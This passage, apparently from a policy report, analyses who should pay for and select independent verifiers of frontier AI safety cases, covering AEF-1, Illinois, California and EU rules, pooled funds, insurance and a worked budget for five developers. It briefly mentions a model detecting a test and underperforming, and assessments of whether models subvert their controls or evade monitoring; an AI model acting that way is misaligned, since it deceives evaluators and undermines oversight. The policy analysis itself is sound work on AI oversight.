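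The forum addresses questions like these in a 19-page standard called AEF-1. Under it, the company that provides the AI system must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. The evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, including equity stakes, and say whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

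Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists several gaps in the standard:

- The question about employment covers only current jobs, so it misses someone who left the company last month or is discussing a job there.
- A competitor may control the evaluator, provided the evaluator discloses any equity the competitor holds.
- No specific question would catch a sister or father with a large stake in the company.
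- Evaluators don't have to disclose their donors' investments in AI companies.
- Nothing prevents a developer from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation.

Two of these gaps have already mattered. In METR's assessment of Anthropic this November, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist correctly recorded that nobody worked for both organizations. Bak-Coleman found the job talks in METR's own disclosures, which went further than the question required. The other gap concerns competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing Anthropic's main rival. Public announcements don't show whether Anthropic still holds that stake or has any control over Goodfire.

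Most of these gaps would be easy to close. The standard could cover the past few years and pending job offers, as medical journals ask their authors about recent interests. Dependence on future access is harder to address. A nonprofit that exists to evaluate frontier models can refuse all money from developers and still be unable to work if they stop inviting it. Disclosure doesn't help much, because readers already know that the evaluator wants to be invited back. The remedy is to take the decision about access away from the developer, which a private standard can't do.

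### Publicly funded testing

Taxpayers fund two national institutes that test frontier models: the UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's technology department, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce. OpenAI reported in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that both institutes tested o3, a model it released in 2025, as did METR, Apollo and a private firm called Pattern Labs. OpenAI supplied early versions of the model as well as the candidates for release. It said it reports findings from such tests in its own published documents "where possible and relevant".

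This is nearly the reverse of HSE's offshore reviews, which operators pay for but do not control. Taxes funded the institutes, so OpenAI had no influence over their budgets, but their work depended on access to the model before release, which OpenAI controlled. If either institute had asked for another month, OpenAI could have launched anyway.

Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* describes a new centre at Binghamton University, where more than 80 scientists will test advanced systems without asking developers for access, and will advise state officials. They will use computers belonging to Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private funders. Developers cannot choose these scientists, edit their advice or stop their work.

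Developers don't have to show the centre's scientists anything either. The centre can study only what companies make public, so it cannot examine an unreleased model. The state's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports from January 2027, which will give the scientists more to study. They still won't be able to examine models that a developer uses only internally, like some of those Transluce will test.

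### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require large frontier AI developers to hire independent auditors. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires an audit every year from January 2028. The Act applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

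The developer retains the auditor, so in practice it will pay for the audit. A law firm's summary on Mondaq describes no role for the state in approving the auditor, the scope or the fee. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier AI safety, and follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which are still very new for frontier AI.

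The developer receives the report and has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Illinois therefore gives the public more to read than British offshore law does, but it restricts developers' choice of verifier less than American dam owners' choice is restricted. A developer unhappy with its 2028 auditor can apparently hire another for 2029.

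The Act's provision on costs covers only the state's own. The emergency management agency may charge large developers fees, divided pro rata, to recover what it spends on administering the Act, but none of that money would go to an auditor.

Penalties are also small for companies of this size. A developer that doesn't have the audit, or doesn't publish or submit a required document, can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A thorough audit might cost more than $1 million, since six days at OpenAI used $400,000 of computing alone. Bad publicity is probably a stronger reason to comply than the penalty.

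### Regulating auditors in California

California regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law to register, and bans unregistered auditors starting in 2029. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher grade, the independent verification organisation, for auditors that can show the state their expertise in assessing AI risks. Newsom then brought some of the deadlines forward into 2027 and asked for advice on placing these organisations inside developers' offices.

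According to another law firm's summary on Mondaq, an auditor may not have any financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not evaluate its own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the audit's subject at the developer within the past 12 months. The last rule closes part of the gap Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1, but only for people who worked on the matter under audit. An ordinary audit fee presumably doesn't count as a forbidden interest, since that would rule out all paid audits.

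Designated verification organisations must also report every year to the state and the legislature on funding sources that are relevant to their independence. These reports could resolve some of the questions about donors, depending on how much detail the state demands.

The laws give developers a reason to buy an audit without forcing them to. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, an audit under SB 813 is relevant to the case but not conclusive. Since the developer benefits, it makes sense for it to pay. But the law will attract companies that expect a respectable result, and those with the most to hide can choose not to have an audit. SB 813 also keeps costs down by letting developers reuse suitable audits they have already paid for.

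### The European Union and the White House

The EU's AI Act is the only arrangement in force that lets a public authority choose experts and have them evaluate a model without the developer's consent. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if it cannot get enough information by asking or wants to investigate a serious risk. It can require access to the model, including its source code. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

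The Act also provides for a scientific panel, which the Commission established on 1 June 2026 with 60 members. At least 80% of them must come from the EU and a few associated European countries. If the panel believes a model poses a concrete risk across the Union, it can issue an alert that lets the Commission start investigating. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

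The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no article that charges the developer for these evaluations, so public funds pay the experts' fees. The EU had an alternative in its Digital Services Act, under which the largest online platforms pay the Commission a yearly fee for their own supervision. TNW points out that the panel's appointment also leaves open who pays for computing. If an investigation on the scale of the Hugging Face inquiry needed $400,000 of credits, the Commission would have to fund them or accept the developer's help.

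The EU relies on developers for routine checks. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models asks companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that could pose a systemic risk. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The code also expects developers to give outside evaluators free access after release. The developer therefore bears the cost of access, but the two sides negotiate the evaluators' pay.

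The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is less demanding. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company commits to having internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

The accord has no legal force. National Law Review notes that the accord sets no qualifications for the auditor, no test of independence and no duty to publish, and does not say that the government will select or approve the auditor. A developer could comply by hiring a firm of its choice and showing the firm's report to a few directors.

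Even so, the accord may have influenced developers more than the state laws have so far. Anthropic cited it when announcing METR's access, and OpenAI said its four assessments supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Both companies had promised embedded evaluators before the accord, so it is hard to tell how much the accord added. It also let OpenAI cite a weaker promise than Altman's.

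### Compliance audits and safety cases

The Illinois audit checks whether a developer complied with the Act, which includes following its own published safety framework. This is different from verifying a safety case. For example, a framework might commit the company to testing every new model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to restricting any model that scores above 50%. If a model scores 40% and the company releases it, the company passes the audit once the auditor confirms that the test took place, that the score was 40% and that the framework allowed the release.

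Someone verifying a safety case for the same model would ask whether a score of 40% means the model is safe. A more skilled tester might get it to score 70%, the model might have detected the test and underperformed, or the threshold might have been too high. A compliance auditor can do a perfect job and still miss the danger, like the platform verifier who audits accurate test records and never asks about the ventilation fans.

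OpenAI's voluntary checks come closer to the second kind of work. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their controls and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Claims like these could be steps in a safety case, and OpenAI says the assessments complement its own safety cases. But thezvi observes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, a check that Illinois will require. A developer needs both kinds of check, because even a sound argument about its safeguards provides little assurance if they aren't in use.

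METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers several developers rather than one. They gave METR their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each developer a private report, and each then approved which of its confidential facts could appear in the public report. The public report lets readers compare developers, but this arrangement gives each company more control over the evidence than Anthropic now has over METR's embedded team.

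METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is the closest thing to a published verification of a frontier AI safety case. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that the danger from AI systems automating research was low enough for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR restated the argument, assessed it, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

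Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and objected to the number of people asked, how the questions were framed and how finely they distinguished between answers. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this.

These criticisms cover the argument as well as the records, and METR published them even though it needs Anthropic's cooperation. That is some evidence against the suspicion that METR goes easy on the company. But Anthropic, unlike an offshore operator, did not need anyone to accept its risk report, so METR's verdict had no legal effect on whether Anthropic could keep offering the model.

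## Choosing a way to pay for verifying AI safety cases

Suppose a legislature gave verdicts like METR's legal force, so that a frontier developer needed an accepted safety case before releasing a model and had to keep it up to date afterwards. Somebody would have to pay for a lot of checking every year. The older industries fund such checking in seven ways, but some of these would suit AI much less well because developing AI differs from running a platform.

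### How AI differs from a reactor or a platform

Very few developers could be charged for verifying frontier AI safety cases. The NRC divides its annual fee among 95 operating reactors, so one closure barely raises the fee for the rest. A regulator of frontier AI might have only five developers to charge. If the largest paid half of a levy and then stopped training new models, the others would face a steep increase. Having few payers also makes a verifier dependent on each of them. A verifier that works only for five developers can't meet a 15% limit on income from any one client.

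If taxes or a pooled fund pay for verification, the verifier does not depend on a developer as its client. But if a pooled fund had only five contributors, each could have a good deal of influence over it. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared auditing in nine high-risk industries and found that public bodies did more of the work where a few companies dominated the market.

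Computing power can be a large part of the cost of verification, and the developer often controls access to it. TNW reported that the Hugging Face inquiry used about $400,000 of credits, which an hourly fee for staff time wouldn't cover. A tax-funded verifier could buy the credits, but it might have to buy them from the company it was checking. If $1 of credits cost OpenAI 40 cents to supply, OpenAI would make a $240,000 profit on a $400,000 purchase. Requiring developers to supply the computing power avoids that profit, but they could then ration it.

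Reviews also have to finish in weeks, because the system keeps changing. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that findings lapse once their assumptions no longer hold. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case that allowed for a year of improvements to an AI model from better prompts and surrounding software, and for some further training. If the model changed more than that, the developer would have to write a new one.

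This speed counts against any method that starts with a negotiation. The response and appeal periods in the American chemical rule could together last longer than the whole review of an AI model. A levy, a pooled fund or a tax-funded budget provides the money before the review starts.

Verifiers are scarce too. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on evaluating the safety of frontier models, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. If every developer asked for the most rigorous audits at once, these organisations could not meet the demand. When developers hire verifiers directly, the richest developer can outbid the others for the best team. High prices attract new verifiers, but slowly, and developers want to hire the same people. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as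 lead writer, lists one co-author who has since joined Anthropic and an adviser who has joined OpenAI.

The last difference is that nobody has settled how safe an AI model must be, or how to show that it is safe enough. Experts had at least recommended a minimum factor of safety for the dam at Brumadinho. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No experiment can measure such a small chance directly, so two competent verifiers could honestly disagree about the same model. That makes direct contracts especially risky, because a developer can get the verdict it wants by hiring an honest verifier who already agrees with it. It is also a good reason to pay for better tests with public money or a levy, since every developer could use them.

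### Licensed verifiers paid by developers

The debate about payment started with who should do the checking. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues named the lack of capacity to review safety cases as one of three obstacles to using them for AI, and asked governments to support outside reviewers. The same year, Stein and colleagues recommended funding public institutes and outside auditors from both public budgets and industry fees.

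*Frontier AI Auditing* then listed alternatives to having the audited developer pay: insurers, funds run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, industry levies, and mixtures of these. It recommended none of them because it found little evidence on how well they work, though it said even a small levy could pay for many more auditors. Other writers, and some legislators, have favored particular options.

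The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed what she calls regulatory markets. A government licenses private regulators and holds them to its safety standards, and every AI developer must pay one of them for oversight. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an Institute for Law and AI essay in AI Frontiers, explains the reasoning behind such proposals before criticising them. Officials understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and rules they set in advance soon go out of date. Private verifiers work closer to the technology, and competition should push them to keep their methods current.

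Several legislatures have taken up versions of the idea. Connecticut has created a pilot in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers.

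AI Frontiers objects that the developer would typically both select and pay its verifier, so verifiers could end up competing to be agreeable. Hadfield answers that the government holds the verifiers to account and can presumably withdraw a licence. But the government would first have to notice that a verifier is lax, and because the catastrophes it wants to prevent are rare, a lax verifier might go for many years without one. If Connecticut approved five organisations and one turned out to be weak, closing it would remove a fifth of the approved verifiers, which would make officials hesitate.

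### California's November report

A state can license verifiers without letting developers choose which one they use. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which California's Government Operations Agency published in November 2026, suggests considering this. Hadfield was one of its four expert advisers. The report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reported that licensed organisations would turn those standards into test procedures and give the state their unredacted findings.

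The state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence or expertise. CalMatters reports that the agency also wants California to consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that AI companies don't hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, because they want to be invited back. METR takes no developer funding, so its problem is access, which state assignment addresses directly.

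State officials who assign verifiers to developers could abuse that power or use it poorly. A governor's appointee could send the strictest verifier to a company that had criticised the governor, or send a team that specialises in biological weapons to check a safety case about hacking. A random draw among qualified verifiers would prevent the first problem. But if only two or three teams were qualified, a developer could guess which one it would get, and excluding one team for a conflict of interest might leave only one candidate.

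California would also have to set the rates and collect the money itself. Otherwise, the developer could still haggle over the price or pay late.

The agency also recommends a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to help fund CalCompute, a public cloud computing project. CalCompute could help with verification, because verifiers need computing power that developers don't control. But the surcharge would make audits more expensive, and developers could reduce what they owe by negotiating smaller audits. It would also raise little money. If developers paid $22.4 million a year in audit fees, a 20% surcharge would bring in about $4.5 million, less than 1% of the $500 million in funding for New York's public computing partnership.

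California's AB 1405 requires the state to set annual registration fees for AI auditors, according to CalMatters. The auditors will probably pass these fees on to their clients, but the fees don't depend on how much work an audit involves, so they give nobody a reason to reduce that work.

None of the report's recommendations has legal force until the legislature acts on it.

### A pooled fund or a federal clearinghouse

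*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the largest developers pay into a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie argue that many assessors are small enough to become dependent on a single developer's contracts, and that donations are too unpredictable to replace those contracts. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at about $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion. Contributions would grow as the companies built more.

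An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to avoid the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool money. Koivula and Tlaie also wanted the fund to rotate assessors among companies and give the assessors a protected way to report interference. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding.

If the fund is voluntary, a developer that disliked a report could stop contributing, and the nonprofit's managers would know this when they chose the next assessor. Capital spending is also an unreliable basis for setting contributions. A developer that rents all its computers might contribute almost nothing, while one that built its own data centres would contribute millions towards checking a similar model. A law could solve both problems by making contributions compulsory and basing them on a developer's revenue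 or use of computing power.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, financed partly by an opt-in industry fee. In the memo, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have constrained the expertise and independence of federal agencies. They therefore want private auditors to do the technical work under government oversight.

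If, as they argue, presidents now have more influence over federal agencies, presidents may also influence the federal clearinghouse they propose, including which auditors it accredits. A nonprofit with a fixed legal mandate might be safer, although Congress would have to write the mandate well. With an opt-in fee, as with the voluntary pooled fund, the developer that most needs checking may stay out. Government departments could reduce this problem by buying AI only from companies that take part.

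### Insurers with their own money at stake

The Institute for Law and AI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that might have to pay for an accident has a reason to find out how likely one is, so it would want a demanding verifier. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommended no payment model, but it identified insurers as deserving particular attention for the same reason.

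Insurance and inspection have a long history together. Koivula and Tlaie describe how a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association for inspecting and insuring steam boilers, from which the TÜV organisations grew. Boilers suited this arrangement because there were many of them and an explosion usually did limited damage in one place, so an association could learn from its losses and afford to pay for them.

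A catastrophe caused by AI could cost far more than any insurer has promised to pay. Suppose a $1.12 million review would reduce the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in 20,000. The review would prevent $5 million of harm on average, so it would be well worth buying. But an insurer whose policy paid out at most $1 billion would save only $50,000 on average, so it would not buy the review. Koivula and Tlaie also doubt that premiums alone would be enough, because AI risks may be global and hit many policyholders at once.

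Insurers would be more useful for smaller and more frequent losses, such as when an AI agent deletes a customer's records. They could collect data on these losses and charge careless developers more. For the catastrophes that safety cases mainly address, a regulator would have to decide how much verification to require, even if an insurer hired the verifier.

### A tax-funded public body

Stein and colleagues thought public bodies should be directly involved in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those in which the tester sees some or all of the model's inner workings. Errors in these tests could harm many people outside the company, and a developer may not want to share such sensitive information with several private firms. Public bodies would oversee private auditors, who could still handle audits of security and company governance, and tests that need only the model's answers.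 The paper cannot show that this division works best, because it compared how industries organise their audits but did not measure how effective those audits were.

Stein and colleagues roughly estimated that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff to follow this advice. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the UK AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding as of January 2026. That money also has to cover research, so the figure isn't the cost of checking models alone.

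The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* gives government bodies the job of verifying what companies claim about their risks and safeguards. Its summary says California will have to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, but does not say who should pay. Australia is considering more public capacity. In November 2026, its government proposed creating an AI safety regulator and requiring frontier developers to allow independent evaluation. A parliamentary committee then recommended more money for the country's AI Safety Institute and "employee-like access" for evaluators, as Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains.

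With public funding, the institute wouldn't depend on developers for money, but a finance minister could cut its budget. A minister who wants a new data centre might also want the institute to avoid upsetting the company planning to build it. It would help if the legislature fixed the budget for five years and the institute had a duty to publish its findings. The institute would also need a legal right to test unreleased models, since neither measure would give it access to them.

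### When the regulator is not satisfied with a developer's case

All these proposals need a rule for what happens after a verifier raises a doubt. In the earlier example, a model from an invented developer, here called Cedar, scored 40% on a biological weapons test with a limit of 50%. The verifier suspects that more skilled testers would get a higher score. Finding out would cost $900,000, with $600,000 for computing and the rest for ten person-months of work at $30,000 each.

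The regulator should decide whether to order the extra testing. The verifier knows the most about what is missing, but it would be recommending more paid work for itself, and Cedar has a reason to say no. As with the other ordered assessments, the regulator should first tell Cedar in writing what is missing and give it a chance to supply it. A week is probably enough, since Cedar may already have run similar tests. Making the regulator pay a quarter of the cost, $225,000, would give it a reason not to order tests over faint doubts.

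California's report would give the state a much stronger power, to halt a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. A doubtful test score falls far short of that standard, so a law also needs an ordinary power to demand more evidence.

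Cedar should supply the computing power to run its own model. Copying the model to a public cluster would give thieves another place to steal it from, and Cedar's engineers already know how to run it. The law could make Cedar set aside a fixed amount of computing before each review starts, so that nobody has to bargain over it after the verifier finds something. This would cost Cedar little if it had spare chips, but close to the full price of the computing if customers were waiting for them.

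A public cluster would be better for analysing the results, provided that the developer's confidential records stayed secure. The verifier would have its own computing, so it would not have to rely on the developer's model the way the Hugging Face investigators did.

Suppose the extra tests raise the score to only 43%, so Cedar was right. As with other ordered assessments, an independent panel should decide who pays by judging the original safety case. If Cedar had used the best available testing method and explained it clearly, the whole sector or the taxpayer should cover the cost. If Cedar had let one junior employee test the model for an afternoon, it should pay even though it was right. The panel would have to use more judgement than a panel for oil platforms, because AI has fewer accepted methods to compare with.

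For a large developer, the delay matters far more than the bill. Elm, another invented company, has revenue of $40 billion a year, or about $770 million a week. If a new model would raise Elm's revenue by 5%, each week of delay costs it more than $38 million, and a refund of $900,000 would make little difference. For Cedar, whose annual revenue is $500 million, a 5% increase is worth about $480,000 a week, so a two-week delay would cost it about as much as the tests.

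Elm will therefore press for a quick end to the testing, no matter who pays. The regulator can reduce that pressure by accepting a narrower safety case. Elm could then release the model to a few hundred vetted companies, with its biology functions switched off, while the testers finish. This requires evidence that the restrictions work, but no new kind of approval.

### An illustrative budget for five developers

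Suppose Cedar, Elm and three other developers each need four reviews a year. A quarterly review is a plausible starting point because California already requires large frontier developers to send it summaries of certain risk assessments every three months, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A developer is "large" under this requirement if its annual revenue is above $500 million, and Cedar's revenue is right at that threshold.

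If each review takes 24 person-months at $30,000 each and uses $400,000 of computing, it costs $1.12 million. Twenty reviews a year would cost $22.4 million, including $8 million for computing. The staff time and the number of reviews are guesses. The computing figure comes from one unusual inquiry into an attack, so it could easily be several times too high or too low for a routine review.

If the other three developers have revenues of $4.5 billion, $10 billion and $25 billion, the total for all five is $80 billion. The table shows what Cedar and Elm would pay under three ways of dividing the cost.

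| How the five developers share the cost | Cedar pays | Share of Cedar's revenue | Elm pays | Share of Elm's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | $4.48 million | 0.90% | $4.48 million | 0.011% |
| In proportion to revenue | $140,000 | 0.028% | $11.2 million | 0.028% |
| Staff costs by revenue; each supplies its own computing | $1.69 million | 0.34% | $8.8 million | 0.022% |

An equal split takes 80 times as large a share of Cedar's revenue as of Elm's. Charging each developer an hourly fee and its own computing costs would have the same result here, because all five need the same amount of work. For a young company that is losing money, $4.48 million could mean hiring about ten fewer engineers, while Elm could pay it without changing any plans.

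Dividing the cost in proportion to revenue means Cedar pays very little, but it also gives Cedar little reason to keep costs down. Another review of Cedar's model would cost $1.12 million, of which Cedar would pay only $7,000. Cedar could submit a confused safety case and let Elm pay for most of the work of sorting it out. Having each developer supply its own computing restores part of the incentive, because an extra review would then cost Cedar about $404,500.

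Elm's share creates a different problem, because Elm would supply half the money under a split by revenue. If it could withdraw, the people running the fund would think about losing that money before publishing anything harsh about Elm's models. The law should therefore make payment compulsory and give contributors no say in choosing verifiers.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rest.

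| Assumption | Total per year | Equal share, as a share of Cedar's revenue | Cedar's bill by revenue | Elm's bill by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $22.4 million | 0.90% | $140,000 | $11.2 million |
| One review a year each | $5.6 million | 0.22% | $35,000 | $2.8 million |
| Monthly reviews | $67.2 million | 2.7% | $420,000 | $33.6 million |
| Staff cost twice as much | $36.8 million | 1.5% | $230,000 | $18.4 million |
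| Ten times the computing | $94.4 million | 3.8% | $590,000 | $47.2 million |
| Elm stops developing models | $17.9 million | 0.90% | $224,000 | None |

Computing makes the biggest difference because its cost could easily grow tenfold if verifiers had to run long tests with thousands of AI agents. Cedar would then owe nearly 4% of its revenue under an equal split, which might make it abandon frontier models. A designer who expects heavy computing should avoid equal shares and be careful about making each developer supply its own computing.

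The last row shows the danger of having few payers. When Elm leaves, the number of reviews falls by a fifth but total revenue falls by half, so every remaining developer's bill rises by 60%. Even so, Cedar would owe only $224,000. A fund could hold a year's spending in reserve to cover the adjustment.

Koivula and Tlaie's fund would comfortably cover the original budget of $22.4 million. At a rate of 0.05%, raising that much takes $44.8 billion of capital spending, less than half the figure they gave for the biggest spender alone. Staff may be harder to find than money. Twenty reviews need 480 person-months, or 40 people working all year, which is about 13% of the field if "a few hundred" means 300. Finishing one review in a month takes 24 people, more than Apollo Research's entire staff on the January estimate. If Cedar and Elm released models in the same month, the fund could afford both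 reviews but might not find 48 people to do them.

### Which arrangement suits which aim

A government that wants checks to start before a new law passes can encourage a voluntary pooled fund. A few developers could set one up in months, and a nonprofit could choose verifiers at random from existing organisations. The developers could close the fund, so it would work best as a temporary arrangement while a legislature decides on a compulsory scheme.

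To let a verifier deliver bad news safely, the state or another independent body should assign the verifier and hold the money. It should also pay for rechecks, as in the Gujarat experiment. Having a second team repeat a third of the work on one review in five would raise the budget by about $1.5 million, to $23.9 million.

To protect small developers, the levy should be proportional to revenue. To stop Cedar from wasting the verifiers' time, the regulator could include four reviews a year in the levy and charge an hourly fee for extra work caused by Cedar's mistakes. The fee should not apply to questions that are new to everyone.

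A promise of several years' work does more to increase the number of verifiers than a high fee for one review, because people won't leave a well-paid job at a developer to join a firm that might have no contract within months. A fund with a five-year levy can make that promise, as can a government that pays for training, but direct contracts usually don't provide work for that long. Rapid growth could lower standards, so new firms might start by repeating parts of an experienced team's work.

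A public body is the best choice for tests that involve secret information about weapons or the model's inner workings. It should have its own budget and computing for analysis, and a legal right of access. Insurance could supplement any of these arrangements by covering ordinary losses, but a government that relied on it to prevent catastrophes would probably get too few checks.

A legislature that wanted most of these things could combine a compulsory levy based on revenue, verifiers assigned by an independent body, and a public institute for the most sensitive tests. Developers would supply the computing needed to run their own models, and small companies would get a rebate if the amount of computing grew. Taxes would pay for the institute's core staff and for research into better tests. The drawback is complexity, because the assigning body, the institute and the regulator could each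 wait for another to act. The law would have to name one of them to make the final decision on every safety case.

A developer that sells the same model in several countries could face a similar bill in each, and the same few verifiers would have to repeat their work. The Australian committee suggests that developers training models abroad could meet its requirements through the network of national AI safety institutes. If Australia accepted a review that Britain had already paid for, it could pay part of the cost and spend its own testers' time on whatever the first review left out.
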